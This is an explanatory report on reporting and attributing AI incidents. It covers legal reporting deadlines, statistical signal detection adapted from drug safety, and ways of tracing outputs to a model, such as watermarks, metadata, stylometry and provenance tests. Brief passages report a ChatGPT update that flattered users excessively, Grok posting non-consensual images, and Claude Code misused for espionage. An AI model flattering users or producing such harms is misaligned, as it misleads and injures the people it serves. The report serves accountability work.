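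New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the trade publication The Paypers. This requirement and a similar one in Illinois take effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which might uncover incidents that a developer failed to report.

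These deadlines suit sudden accidents better than slow harms, because the point at which a developer has "discovered" a pattern is debatable. Mengesha and colleagues also note that the California and New York laws apply to only a few companies and don't require those companies to publish their reports. The public databases may therefore gain little from these laws.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents to the national authorities. The provider must report once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The link can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. The report is due within 15 days of the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10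 days for a death, where suspicion of a causal link is enough, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can file an incomplete report first and add to it later. Before informing the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

This standard is reasonable for collecting evidence, since a provider that waited for proof might never report. But the duty will have little practical effect for now, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

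It is also unclear whether the European Commission has finalised its guidance on Article 73. The Commission opened a consultation on the draft in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The draft is therefore best treated as an indication of how authorities may read the Act.

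Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", a requirement quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The postponement for high-risk systems doesn't cover this duty. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for companies not to report.

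### What a report needs to contain

A report can satisfy an official template and still be of little use for attribution. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 fields for the OECD, of which seven are mandatory: the title, description, supporting material, severity, type of harm, details of the person reporting, and how the AI relates to the incident. The system's name and version, the companies behind it and the date are all optional. Perset and colleagues keep the mandatory list short to make reporting easier. Many victims couldn't supply the optional details, but a company reporting on its own product can.

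For attribution, a report should have at least seven fields. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Scribe 4.2, fine-tuned by the vendor | Separates a new fault from an old one |
| Deployer | Northfield Clinic, default settings | Shows whether errors follow the model or the workplace |
| Time | Note written 3 March, error found 19 May | Places the event before or after a change |
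| Exposure | 12,000 notes written that month | Allows a rate to be calculated |
| Harm | False penicillin allergy, less suitable drug given | Allows comparison with similar cases |
| Evidence | Recording, raw transcript and final note | Lets someone else check the claim |
| Confidence | Error confirmed, version inferred from date | Keeps guesses apart from facts |

The AI system's version is the field most likely to be missing. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public repository, and found a version field in neither. Editors of the AI Incident Database now record the product or model when they know it, but the main fields in their guide still don't include one for the version.

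Suppose version 4.1 of the invented Scribe model produces two million notes and 40 reported errors, while version 4.2 produces two million notes and 200 reported errors. The rates are 2 and 10 per 100,000, so the newer version looks five times worse. Without version numbers, an investigator sees 240 errors in four million notes, or 6 per 100,000, and has no reason to suspect the update. Dates would help if every clinic had switched on the same day, but clinics often update at different times. The investigator might then blame individual clinics for a fault in the model, or ask the developer to fix a version that was working well. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to rely on the product's name in place of the version number.

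### Why press counts are not rates

Calculating a rate of harm requires a count of harms and a measure of exposure, such as the number of users or conversations. Databases built from press reports have a distorted count and usually no measure of exposure.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through to reach an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's role, record the incident and report it, and whoever runs the database then has to pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. Because losses compound across the stages, fewer than 2 percent of cases would reach the database if half passed each stage, compared with about 26 percent if 80 percent passed each stage. Two equally common harms with these pass rates could therefore differ almost seventeenfold in the records. Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers are more likely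 to reach the database than slow harms to people with little public voice.

The team's work on chatbots and self-harm shows why exposure matters. Using figures from OpenAI and estimates of chatbot use, the team calculated that American users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The number in which chatbots responded badly rose by two-thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent. Chatbots had probably become safer per conversation, though someone who looked only at the rising number of incidents might conclude the opposite.

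These rough estimates assume that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. When the team allowed for uncertainty, they found only a 59 percent probability that exposure was rising while the rate of harm was falling. Even so, the estimates give some indication of how the rate of harm is changing, which can't be determined from incident counts alone.

Press databases can still provide a minimum number of known cases if someone removes duplicates and checks the claims. Inferring trends from them is riskier, because journalists' interest also changes. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the OECD's own data as a record of media coverage. According to the home page of the OECD's monitor, incidents have recently attracted more attention while falling as a share of all AI news. For harms that are very common or too private to reach the press, Mengesha and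 colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

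## Testing whether reports point to one system

Drug-safety agencies, like the editors of AI incident databases, collect voluntary reports without a reliable measure of exposure. They check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, rather than calculating a rate of harm. Anyone with a large enough collection of reports could apply this method, called **disproportionality analysis**, to AI models.

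### Two ratios

Suppose a public reporting service holds 7,000 reports about AI models, after its staff have merged duplicates. The numbers are invented.

| | Self-harm | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Other models | 90 | 5,910 | 6,000 |

The **proportional reporting ratio** (PRR) is a harm's share of the reports about one model divided by its share of the reports about the others. Self-harm makes up 60 of 1,000 reports about model A (6 percent) and 90 of 6,000 reports about the other models (1.5 percent), so the PRR is 6 / 1.5 = 4.0.

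The **reporting odds ratio** (ROR) compares odds, which are the number of self-harm reports divided by the number of all other reports. Here the ROR is (60/940) ÷ (90/5,910), or about 4.2. The two ratios are close whenever the harm makes up a small share of all reports.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds for a signal. For the ROR, these are at least three reports and a 95 percent confidence interval entirely above 1. For the PRR, a common rule is a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) of at least 4. Model A easily meets these thresholds, with an ROR interval of about 3.0 to 5.9 and a chi-square of about 81.

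This doesn't mean that model A's users are four times as likely to harm themselves. Suppose A has 100 million users and the other models have 100 million between them. Then A has 0.6 self-harm reports per million users and the others have 0.9. A's ratio is high only because its users rarely complain about anything else.

The ratio can also hide a problem. If A went offline for a day and 3,000 users complained, self-harm would make up 60 of 4,000 reports, or 1.5 percent, and the PRR would fall to 1.0. The signal would disappear even though the self-harm reports had not changed. Drug-safety specialists call this masking, and they check for it by repeating the calculation without the reports that might be causing it.

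Reports about semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, show that a signal can fall far short of proof. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues, 2024) found 94 reports of suicidal thoughts linked to semaglutide in the WHO's global database. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) was 1.45, with a confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.77. Comparing semaglutide only with dapagliflozin, another diabetes drug, raised the ROR to 5.56.

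The American drug regulator, the FDA (2026), then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials of semaglutide and similar drugs in 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also followed 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either a drug of this type or one of dapagliflozin's type, and found no increase in intentional self-harm. The FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the labels. The signal was worth investigating, but 5.56 was a very poor estimate of the risk.

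### Checking after every report

An agency that waits a year to analyse its reports may leave people exposed to a harmful product, but one that runs an ordinary statistical test every week has 52 chances a year to raise a false alarm. Testing many combinations adds more chances. With 20 models and 50 kinds of harm, there are 1,000 pairs to test, and if each test has a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 25 harmless pairs will look suspicious. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which did not adequately address this problem.

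In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a method that handles both repeated checks and many comparisons. It is meant to find groups that one system harms more than others, such as applicants of a certain age and race whom a lender wrongly rejects.

The investigator begins with **base shares**, each group's share of the system's users. Suppose men under 30 make up 10 percent of users. If the system treats everyone alike and everyone is equally likely to report, these men should file about 10 percent of the reports.

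The investigator then chooses a factor, β (beta), for how much over-representation to tolerate. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that a group's share of reports is at most β times its base share. With β set at 2, the null hypothesis for men under 30 is that they file no more than 20 percent of reports. A β above 1 allows for some groups complaining more readily than others.

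Next comes the **sequential test**, which the investigator updates with each new report. Dai and colleagues offer several versions, one of which works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar. Each report from a man under 30 multiplies her money by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If young men file exactly 20 percent of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so she can expect no gain. If they file fewer, she can expect to lose. A large pot of money is therefore evidence that young men file more than 20 percent. (The real test adjusts the size of each bet in light of earlier reports.)

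A theorem called Ville's inequality shows that if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that her dollar *ever* grows to more than ten dollars is at most one in ten, however long she plays. The investigator can therefore check the evidence after every report without pushing the chance of a false alarm above that limit.

To account for testing many groups, Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 29 groups and an overall limit of 10 percent, each gambler has to reach $290 instead of $10. The money grows by multiplication, so the number of reports needed rises much less than the target does. If young men actually file 40 percent of reports, the gambler typically needs about 23 reports to reach $10 and about 56 to reach $290.

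The other versions count the reports from each group and raise an alarm when the count exceeds what the null hypothesis allows by a large enough margin. One uses a wide margin that is valid for any number of reports. Another uses a narrower margin, which detects problems sooner but is only approximately valid. The investigator therefore has to ignore alarms from the first few dozen reports when using it.

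### From excess reports to excess harm

A group may file many reports because it suffers more harm or because it reports more of the harm it suffers. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues use what they call the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of actual harms. They let *b* be the most by which a group's ratio could exceed the average for all users.

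A group's over-representation among reports equals its relative risk multiplied by its relative tendency to report. Relative risk here means the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for everyone, a slightly different comparison from the usual one between exposed and unexposed people. If the over-representation is at least β and the tendency to report is at most *b*, it follows that:

relative risk ≥ β / *b*

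In their example, no group files more than *b* = 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm. If the test shows that a group is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, meaning it suffers harm at least 40 percent more often than average. But reports alone aren't enough to determine *b*. If its true value were 1.75, the bound would fall to 1 and the excess reports would not be evidence of excess harm.

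Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With 29 groups defined by age and sex and β set at 2, all three versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 before any other group. Later research confirmed that these men were at higher risk. The approximate count needed 34 reports, reached by 22 February 2021. The betting test needed 61 and the stricter count 69, both reached in late March. These detections were quick, but the researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for. They also had government data on who had been vaccinated, and most AI products have no public equivalent of that data.

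Their second trial used mortgage decisions from 2019. Some 183,000 people had applied to three large American lenders and been rejected, and the harm in question was rejection despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. No reporting system existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated one, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, and three assumptions about who would complain. The betting test gave these averages over 100 runs:

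| Who reports | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | True relative risk of first group flagged | Reports needed at β = 1.8 | True relative risk of first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone rejected | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups that really were worse off, even when most complaints came from people with weak cases. It did better here than its guarantee. Under the three assumptions, the group most inclined to report had 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7 times the average number of reports per harm (*b*). With β at 1.2, the bound β/*b* is below 1 in every case, so it doesn't guarantee that a flagged group is worse off. An investigator with real reports wouldn't know the true risks, so they couldn't tell whether the test had done equally well.

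The table also shows that raising β from 1.2 to a stricter 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by between 11 and 26. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which is mathematically valid on the same data.

### Comparing models instead of people

Dai and colleagues compare groups of people who use one system. They note that grouping people by the batch of a drug they received would help find a badly made batch. Successive versions of one model are fairly similar to batches. Using the test to compare rival models extends it further, and their trials don't show that this works.

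To use the extension, the investigator must know each model's share of usage, which replaces the base share. The extension also assumes that users of different models have similar reporting habits. The reports must also name the right model, which is a separate problem.

In the invented table, model A accounts for 60 of the 150 self-harm reports, or 40 percent. If A handles 10 percent of all conversations, its share of reports is four times its share of conversations, and the betting test with β at 2 would flag it. If A's users also file no more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, A's rate of self-harm is at least 2/1.25 = 1.6 times the average. But if A handles 40 percent of conversations, it has no excess of reports.

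Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using disproportionality ratios to compare the safety of drugs, because agencies seldom know how many people take each drug, and because doctors and patients report problems with some drugs more readily than with others.

It is still worth calculating both the PRR and the over-representation relative to usage, because different things distort them. If A's users report every kind of problem twice as often as other people, the PRR doesn't change, because both their self-harm reports and their other reports double. But A's share of self-harm reports rises, which could mislead the sequential test. The day offline lowers the PRR but doesn't change A's share of self-harm reports. If the two methods agree, neither distortion is likely to explain the whole signal.

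### Misleading signals and how to check them

**Publicity** can prompt people to report harms they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Suppose that 45 of model A's 60 self-harm reports, and 155 of its other reports, arrived after a newspaper story about A and suicide. Before the story, self-harm made up 15 of 800 reports, or about 1.9 percent. If self-harm made up 1.5 percent of other models' reports throughout, A's PRR before the story was only 1.25. Investigators can check for this effect by plotting the ratio over time and recalculating it using only reports filed before the coverage. A low early ratio doesn't rule out the model as a cause, because 15 reports is a small sample and some victims may not have connected their experience with the model until they read the story.

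Publicity also affects which problems come to light. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users shared so many examples on Twitter that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Reddit threads about users who had developed delusions during long conversations did not lead to as decisive a response. One reason may be that flattery was easy to illustrate in a funny post, and the posts made it obvious that many people had the same complaint.

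**Lawyers' advertising** can distort the figures far more. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied American reports of bone death outside the jaw. The ROR was 157.9 for tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug targeted by mass lawsuits, and lawyers had filed 84.5 percent of the 7,027 cases. Among reports from health professionals alone, the ROR was 6.33. It was 6.24 in Canada, based on only three cases, and 10.5 in Japan. *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* found a similar pattern for the cancer drug docetaxel, with an exceptionally high ratio for hair loss that was much lower among reports from health professionals.

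Deleting the lawyers' reports still leaves the many that their clients file themselves. Qi and colleagues found that 46 of their 47 signals remained after they removed reports labelled as coming from lawyers, but 35 remained when they kept only health professionals' reports. A better check is to repeat the analysis with reports from people who have no stake in a lawsuit, and in countries with little litigation. For AI, these people might be doctors or teachers. The reporting form could also ask whether a law firm had suggested the report. A claimant's report may still be true, and it may be better documented than most.

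Differences between users can make a safe model look dangerous. If model A is popular as a companion for lonely people, its users may be at higher risk of self-harm before they open the app. To check for this, investigators can compare people in similar circumstances. When Schoretsanitis and colleagues left out reports that mentioned antidepressants, the reporting odds ratio (ROR) for semaglutide fell from 1.45 to 1.28, and a second measure no longer met its threshold. In the Japanese data on tenofovir, the ROR fell from 10.5 to 2.75 when Qi and colleagues looked only at patients with HIV.

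The comparison can also be too narrow. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that a cancer drug's damage to the heart may go unnoticed when the drug is compared with other cancer drugs that also damage the heart. Similarly, a harmful companion app could look normal when compared with other harmful ones. It is safer to start with all reports and then see how the ratio changes with narrower groups.

**Unknown denominators** are harder to fix from outside, since companies rarely publish detailed usage figures. If they won't provide them, an investigator can calculate how large model A's share of usage would have to be to account for its share of the reports. A has 40 percent of self-harm reports, so it is over-represented by a factor of more than two if its share of usage is below 20 percent, and not over-represented if its share is 40 percent or more. Even a rough survey may show which is closer to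 the truth. The survey should measure the relevant kind of use, because a model with 10 percent of all conversations might have half of those about emotional distress.

A negative control is an outcome that the product can't plausibly cause. It can expose errors in the usage figures or in the assumption of similar reporting habits. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) applied 93 negative controls, including bruised toes, to health records from the 2009–10 swine flu vaccination campaign. One of their two study designs, which compared rates with the previous year's, tended to find an excess even for these outcomes. Correcting for this kind of error mattered more than correcting for repeated testing. For AI models, a control might be complaints about a payment service that all the products share. If model A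 were also over-represented fourfold in those complaints, its apparent excess of self-harm would be much less convincing.

Coordinated false reports threaten any open reporting system, since a competitor or a hostile group could file them in bulk. Sequential tests are especially vulnerable because they react quickly. In the simplified betting example, ten consecutive reports from one group turn a dollar into more than $290. Requiring a minimum number of reports before any alarm helps a little, but a determined attacker can send more.

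Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest verifying a subset of reports to learn about reporting behaviour, which can also uncover fabricated reports. An investigator could draw reports at random, ask for the original conversations, and look for copied wording or sudden bursts of reports from new accounts. If 24 of model A's 60 self-harm reports proved false, removing them would leave 36 self-harm reports out of 976 in total, and the PRR would fall from 4.0 to about 2.5. Reports about other models need the same scrutiny, because removing false reports only for model A would bias the comparison.

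## Identifying the model behind an output

Comparing models by the harms reported for each only works if the reports name the right model, and victims often can't tell which one they encountered. Someone who receives a fraudulent letter, for example, sees only the letter. An investigator who starts from the output may want to identify the company whose technology produced it, the model and version, and the account used to request it. No single method can reliably identify all of these.

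### Signed metadata

AI companies can attach a signed note to a file that records where it came from. Most follow an open standard called C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing software also use. When an AI system makes a picture, the company's software writes the note, calculates a short code from the picture's contents and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the picture or the note, the check fails.

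A valid signature is strong evidence that a particular company's system handled the file, because a forger would need the company's secret key. Anything else it reveals depends on what the company puts in the note attached to the file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the notes on files made by its model Claude show only that Claude was involved.

A missing note is much weaker evidence, because ordinary file handling can accidentally remove the metadata and anyone can delete it deliberately. TechInformed describes a partial remedy in the C2PA standard, in which the company stores a copy of the note elsewhere and recovers it using an invisible watermark or an image fingerprint.

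Signed metadata doesn't work for plain text, which has nowhere to hold it. It also helps little with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the person running the model decides whether to sign its outputs.

### Watermarks in text

A statistical watermark is a pattern in the words themselves. Google has used one called SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024, and Anthropic now uses a version of it in Claude. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is and draws one at random. SynthID-Text changes how the draw works:

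1. The model draws several candidate tokens in the usual way.
2. A secret key, combined with the preceding tokens, gives each candidate a score that looks random.
3. The candidates compete in a knockout tournament, where the higher score wins each match, and the model writes the winner.

Readers don't notice, because the model might have chosen any of the candidates anyway. But the finished text has more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce, and anyone with the key can recalculate the scores and check.

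A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose every token scores either 0 or 1, and half the tokens in ordinary text score 1. If the model picks the higher-scoring of two different candidates each time, up to 75 percent of its tokens will score 1. The real figure will be lower, suppose 60 percent, because the model often has only one sensible choice. A marked passage of 200 tokens then has about 120 that score 1. Unmarked text would average 100 and reach at least 120 only about once in 350 passages. At 400 tokens, the count is about 240 instead of 200, which unmarked text would reach about once in 27,000 passages. Computer code leaves the model less choice, so the figure there might be only 52 percent, and even 400 tokens of such code would look much like unmarked text.

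Outsiders can't run controlled tests on the watermarks in Gemini or Claude, so *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked texts, it found 39 percent of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 percent at 400. On code, the detector did barely better than chance, and 25 to 31 percent of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

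Results were worse in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), where a SynthID setup detected only 20 percent of its own marked texts and wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of human ones, including a standard typing-test sentence. The companies' own detectors may well do better, since Google has also released a detector trained on examples. But *TextSeal* (2026) avoids trained detectors and uses a formula whose false alarm rate can be calculated, because a false alarm in a legal case can be a wrongful accusation.

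A watermark usually remains detectable after light editing if the passage is long enough, but usually not after thorough rewording. In the forensic test, the detector found 59 SynthID texts, but only one of them was still detectable after paraphrasing.

Even a correct detection of Claude's watermark shows only that Claude probably had a part in the text, not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it. If a person wrote a libellous article in Russian and Claude translated it into English, the English version would carry the watermark. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation.

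Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a separate watermark key and trace a text to a customer by checking which key fits. Outsiders could not tell that it was doing this. A watermark can also carry a message. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) adapts SynthID-Text to carry 16, 32 or 64 bits. Sixteen bits are enough to label 65,536 model versions, and 64 would be enough to label every account in the world. This would make attribution far easier, but it would also let companies trace what people write anonymously.

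Each company has its own watermark keys, and there is no shared detector. An investigator with an unknown text has to try each company's detector in turn, which increases the risk of a false alarm. If 20 companies' detectors each have a 1 percent false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, an unmarked text has about an 18 percent chance of being flagged by at least one.

Image watermarks can carry messages too. *SynthID-Image* (2025) tests several such watermarks on 10,000 photographs, altered in 30 common ways, with detectors set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. For open-weight models, watermarks like SynthID-Text have the same weakness as metadata, because whoever runs the model controls how it samples tokens.

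### Recognising a model by its habits

Models also have writing habits that nobody designed to identify them. Anthropic mentions that AI models overuse the word "quietly", for example. Software can learn a particular model's habits from samples of its writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart texts by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and much of the pattern remained when another model reworded or translated the texts.

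The classifier only had to choose among five models, one of which had written each text. It would also have attributed a text by a sixth model or a person to one of the five. Real investigations rarely start with such a short and complete list of candidates. A model's writing style can also change with an update, so the samples have to be recent.

Commercial AI detectors try to determine whether a text came from AI at all, not which model wrote it. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. Such tools also tend to flag people writing in a second language, because their more limited vocabulary looks predictable. A match in style is therefore a reasonable way to choose which company to ask first, but it is weak evidence on its own.

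Investigators can learn more if the suspect system is still running. For example, if a fraudulent website has a chatbot, they can ask it and known models the same questions and compare the answers.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

A website's chatbot might run a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so its answers still resemble the original model's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this resemblance to test whether one model derives from another. The investigator gives many random prompts to the chatbot's model, the model it may derive from, and a set of unrelated control models, then counts how often the chatbot's output matches the output of each of the others.

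Suppose the suspect model gives the same answer as its possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and matches no control model on more than 480. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the suspect is probably derived from the possible parent. The test needs controls because all language models agree on many easy prompts. In trials with more than 600 models, the test identified 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive findings were correct.

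*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for traces of the order of a model's training data. The title compares a language model to a palimpsest, a parchment scraped clean and written on again, because later training examples partly overwrite earlier ones and leave stronger traces. Models descended from the original also show this pattern. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model has no reason to show it.

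The test was very strong when the investigators could query the suspect model. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of seeing such a pattern by coincidence was around one in 100 million or lower. The test is harder to use on text alone. One approach needed several hundred thousand tokens, while another needed only a few hundred but required repeating the last part of the original model's training. Either way, the developer must have kept a record of the training order.

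Derivation tests work on open-weight models, where watermarks and company records are often missing. The tests can identify the original model and therefore its developer, but not who modified or used it.

### Matching outputs to a provider's records

Investigators usually need the records of the company that ran the model to find the account behind an output. If the company stores outputs, its staff can search them for a distinctive passage and find the model version, the time, the account and the user's instructions. This depends on how long the company keeps its logs.

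An exact match for a 40-word sentence is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a short message such as "Your parcel could not be delivered" might match thousands of accounts. Searching for edited text is harder because the software has to accept approximate matches and will return more false matches. Companies rarely publish error rates for these searches. A matching account also may not identify the person responsible, because criminals use stolen accounts and a business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may have one account for all its customers.

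Providers' records are especially useful for tracing harmful actions. An AI agent that breaks into a network may leave behind only a few short commands, which is too little text for a watermark, but its provider may have a record of the whole session.

| Method | What it can identify | After editing | With open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Company, sometimes version and time | Easily lost | Only if the operator adds it |
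| Text watermark | Usually the company | Survives light editing | Only if the operator applies it |
| Writing habits | Model or family of models | Partly survives | Works with enough samples |
| Derivation test | Original model | Best with a running model | Works well |
| Provider records | Version, time and account | Needs approximate search | No central records |

### How much one flag is worth

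Even an accurate detector can often be wrong about the texts it flags if the model wrote only a small share of the texts checked. Suppose a bank's customers forward 10,000 fraudulent messages, and one model wrote 2 percent of them, or 200. A detector recognises 99 percent of the model's texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It therefore flags 198 of the model's messages and 98 of the other 9,800. The chance that a flagged message came from the model is 198 out of 296, or about 67 percent.

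This imaginary detector is much better than those in the published tests. A flag would be right about 55 percent of the time with Nemecek and colleagues' best result at 400 tokens, and only 7 percent of the time with the error rates from the forensic test.

A stricter threshold would make the detector's flags more reliable. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of other texts and still caught 80 percent of the model's, about 94 percent of its flags would be correct. Investigators can also narrow the pool to messages the model is more likely to have written. If they estimate from payment records that it wrote half the messages in a group, a flag from the original detector is 99 percent likely to be correct within that group. If two messages certainly came from the same source and the detector flags both, the probability that the model wrote them rises from 67 percent to more than 99 percent,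 as long as the detector's errors are independent.

The same detector can estimate the model's share of the whole pool quite well, using this formula:

share = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the flag rate is 296 in 10,000, or 2.96 percent, so the share is (0.0296 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.02, or 2 percent. With sampling error, the 95 percent range is about 1.7 to 2.3 percent. Even a detector that recognised only 59 percent of the model's texts would give a range of about 1.5 to 2.5 percent. An investigator could therefore be confident that the model wrote roughly 200 of the messages, but could not prove that it wrote any particular one.

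The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 2 percent instead of 1, the same 296 flags would imply a share of only 1 percent. If it were nearly 3 percent, the flags would be no evidence that the model had written anything. Investigators can check the rate by running the detector on similar messages from before the watermark existed. Rewording the model's texts makes the detector miss more of them than expected, so the estimate comes out too low.

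### A known system and a hidden one

In early 2026, Grok's own account on X posted images it had made of people without their consent, so these methods weren't needed to trace the images to Grok. But the account name didn't identify which version of the model was behind them.

An investigator also could not use the account name to trace images that people made privately in Grok's app or copied to other sites without the original post. Tracing those would require a surviving mark or the company's records.

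Scams and influence campaigns are usually harder to trace. The operators hide who they are and may use one company's model to write a script, a second company's to make a video and an open-weight model to translate it. The video's watermark, if it survives, leads only to the second company.

Providers have traced most of the known cases by looking for suspicious behaviour in accounts on their own services. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its programming tool. It investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, and published a report in November. In an October 2025 threat report, OpenAI described operations that used several companies' models. In one, a Russian-linked group used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator.

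OpenAI could see the prompts in such a case, but not necessarily the finished videos or who watched them. The video company might have the videos but know nothing about the wider campaign. To connect the prompts to the videos, the companies would have to share account details or examples, or an outside investigator would have to find the published videos and ask both companies about them. Identifying the model also does not establish whether it made any difference to the crime, which is a question for the discussion of causation.

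Threat reports are good evidence that particular accounts misused a model, because the provider can see what the users asked for, but they don't reliably show which model criminals use most. A provider that looks harder will find more cases, and nobody has comparable records for open-weight models. Providers also choose what to publish, and outsiders can rarely check the underlying logs.

### What the law requires

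Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark text, images, video and audio output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). On 2 December 2026, the EU also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent.

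The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Images, video, audio and text in suitable file formats generally need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text longer than 200 tokens needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. The code acknowledges that these plain-text watermarks may be less reliable than those on very long texts. At 200 tokens, the detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested missed 61 percent of watermarked passages.

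The code is voluntary, but the European Commission has judged it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. Signatories may restrict their text detectors to verified experts. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, and the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers among those who can apply for access.

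The European rules are meant to show that something came from AI, so the code doesn't require the mark to name the model's version. California's rules are more useful for attribution. The text of SB 1000, published by CalMatters (2026), requires a hidden disclosure that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. A provider that kept suitable records could use the identifier to find the account. But the requirement applies only to images, video and audio, and only as far as technically feasible.

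California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 amended it with immediate effect on 30 September. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amendment removed that threshold, so the act now covers small providers whose systems are publicly accessible in the state. They must also offer a free tool for checking their disclosures.

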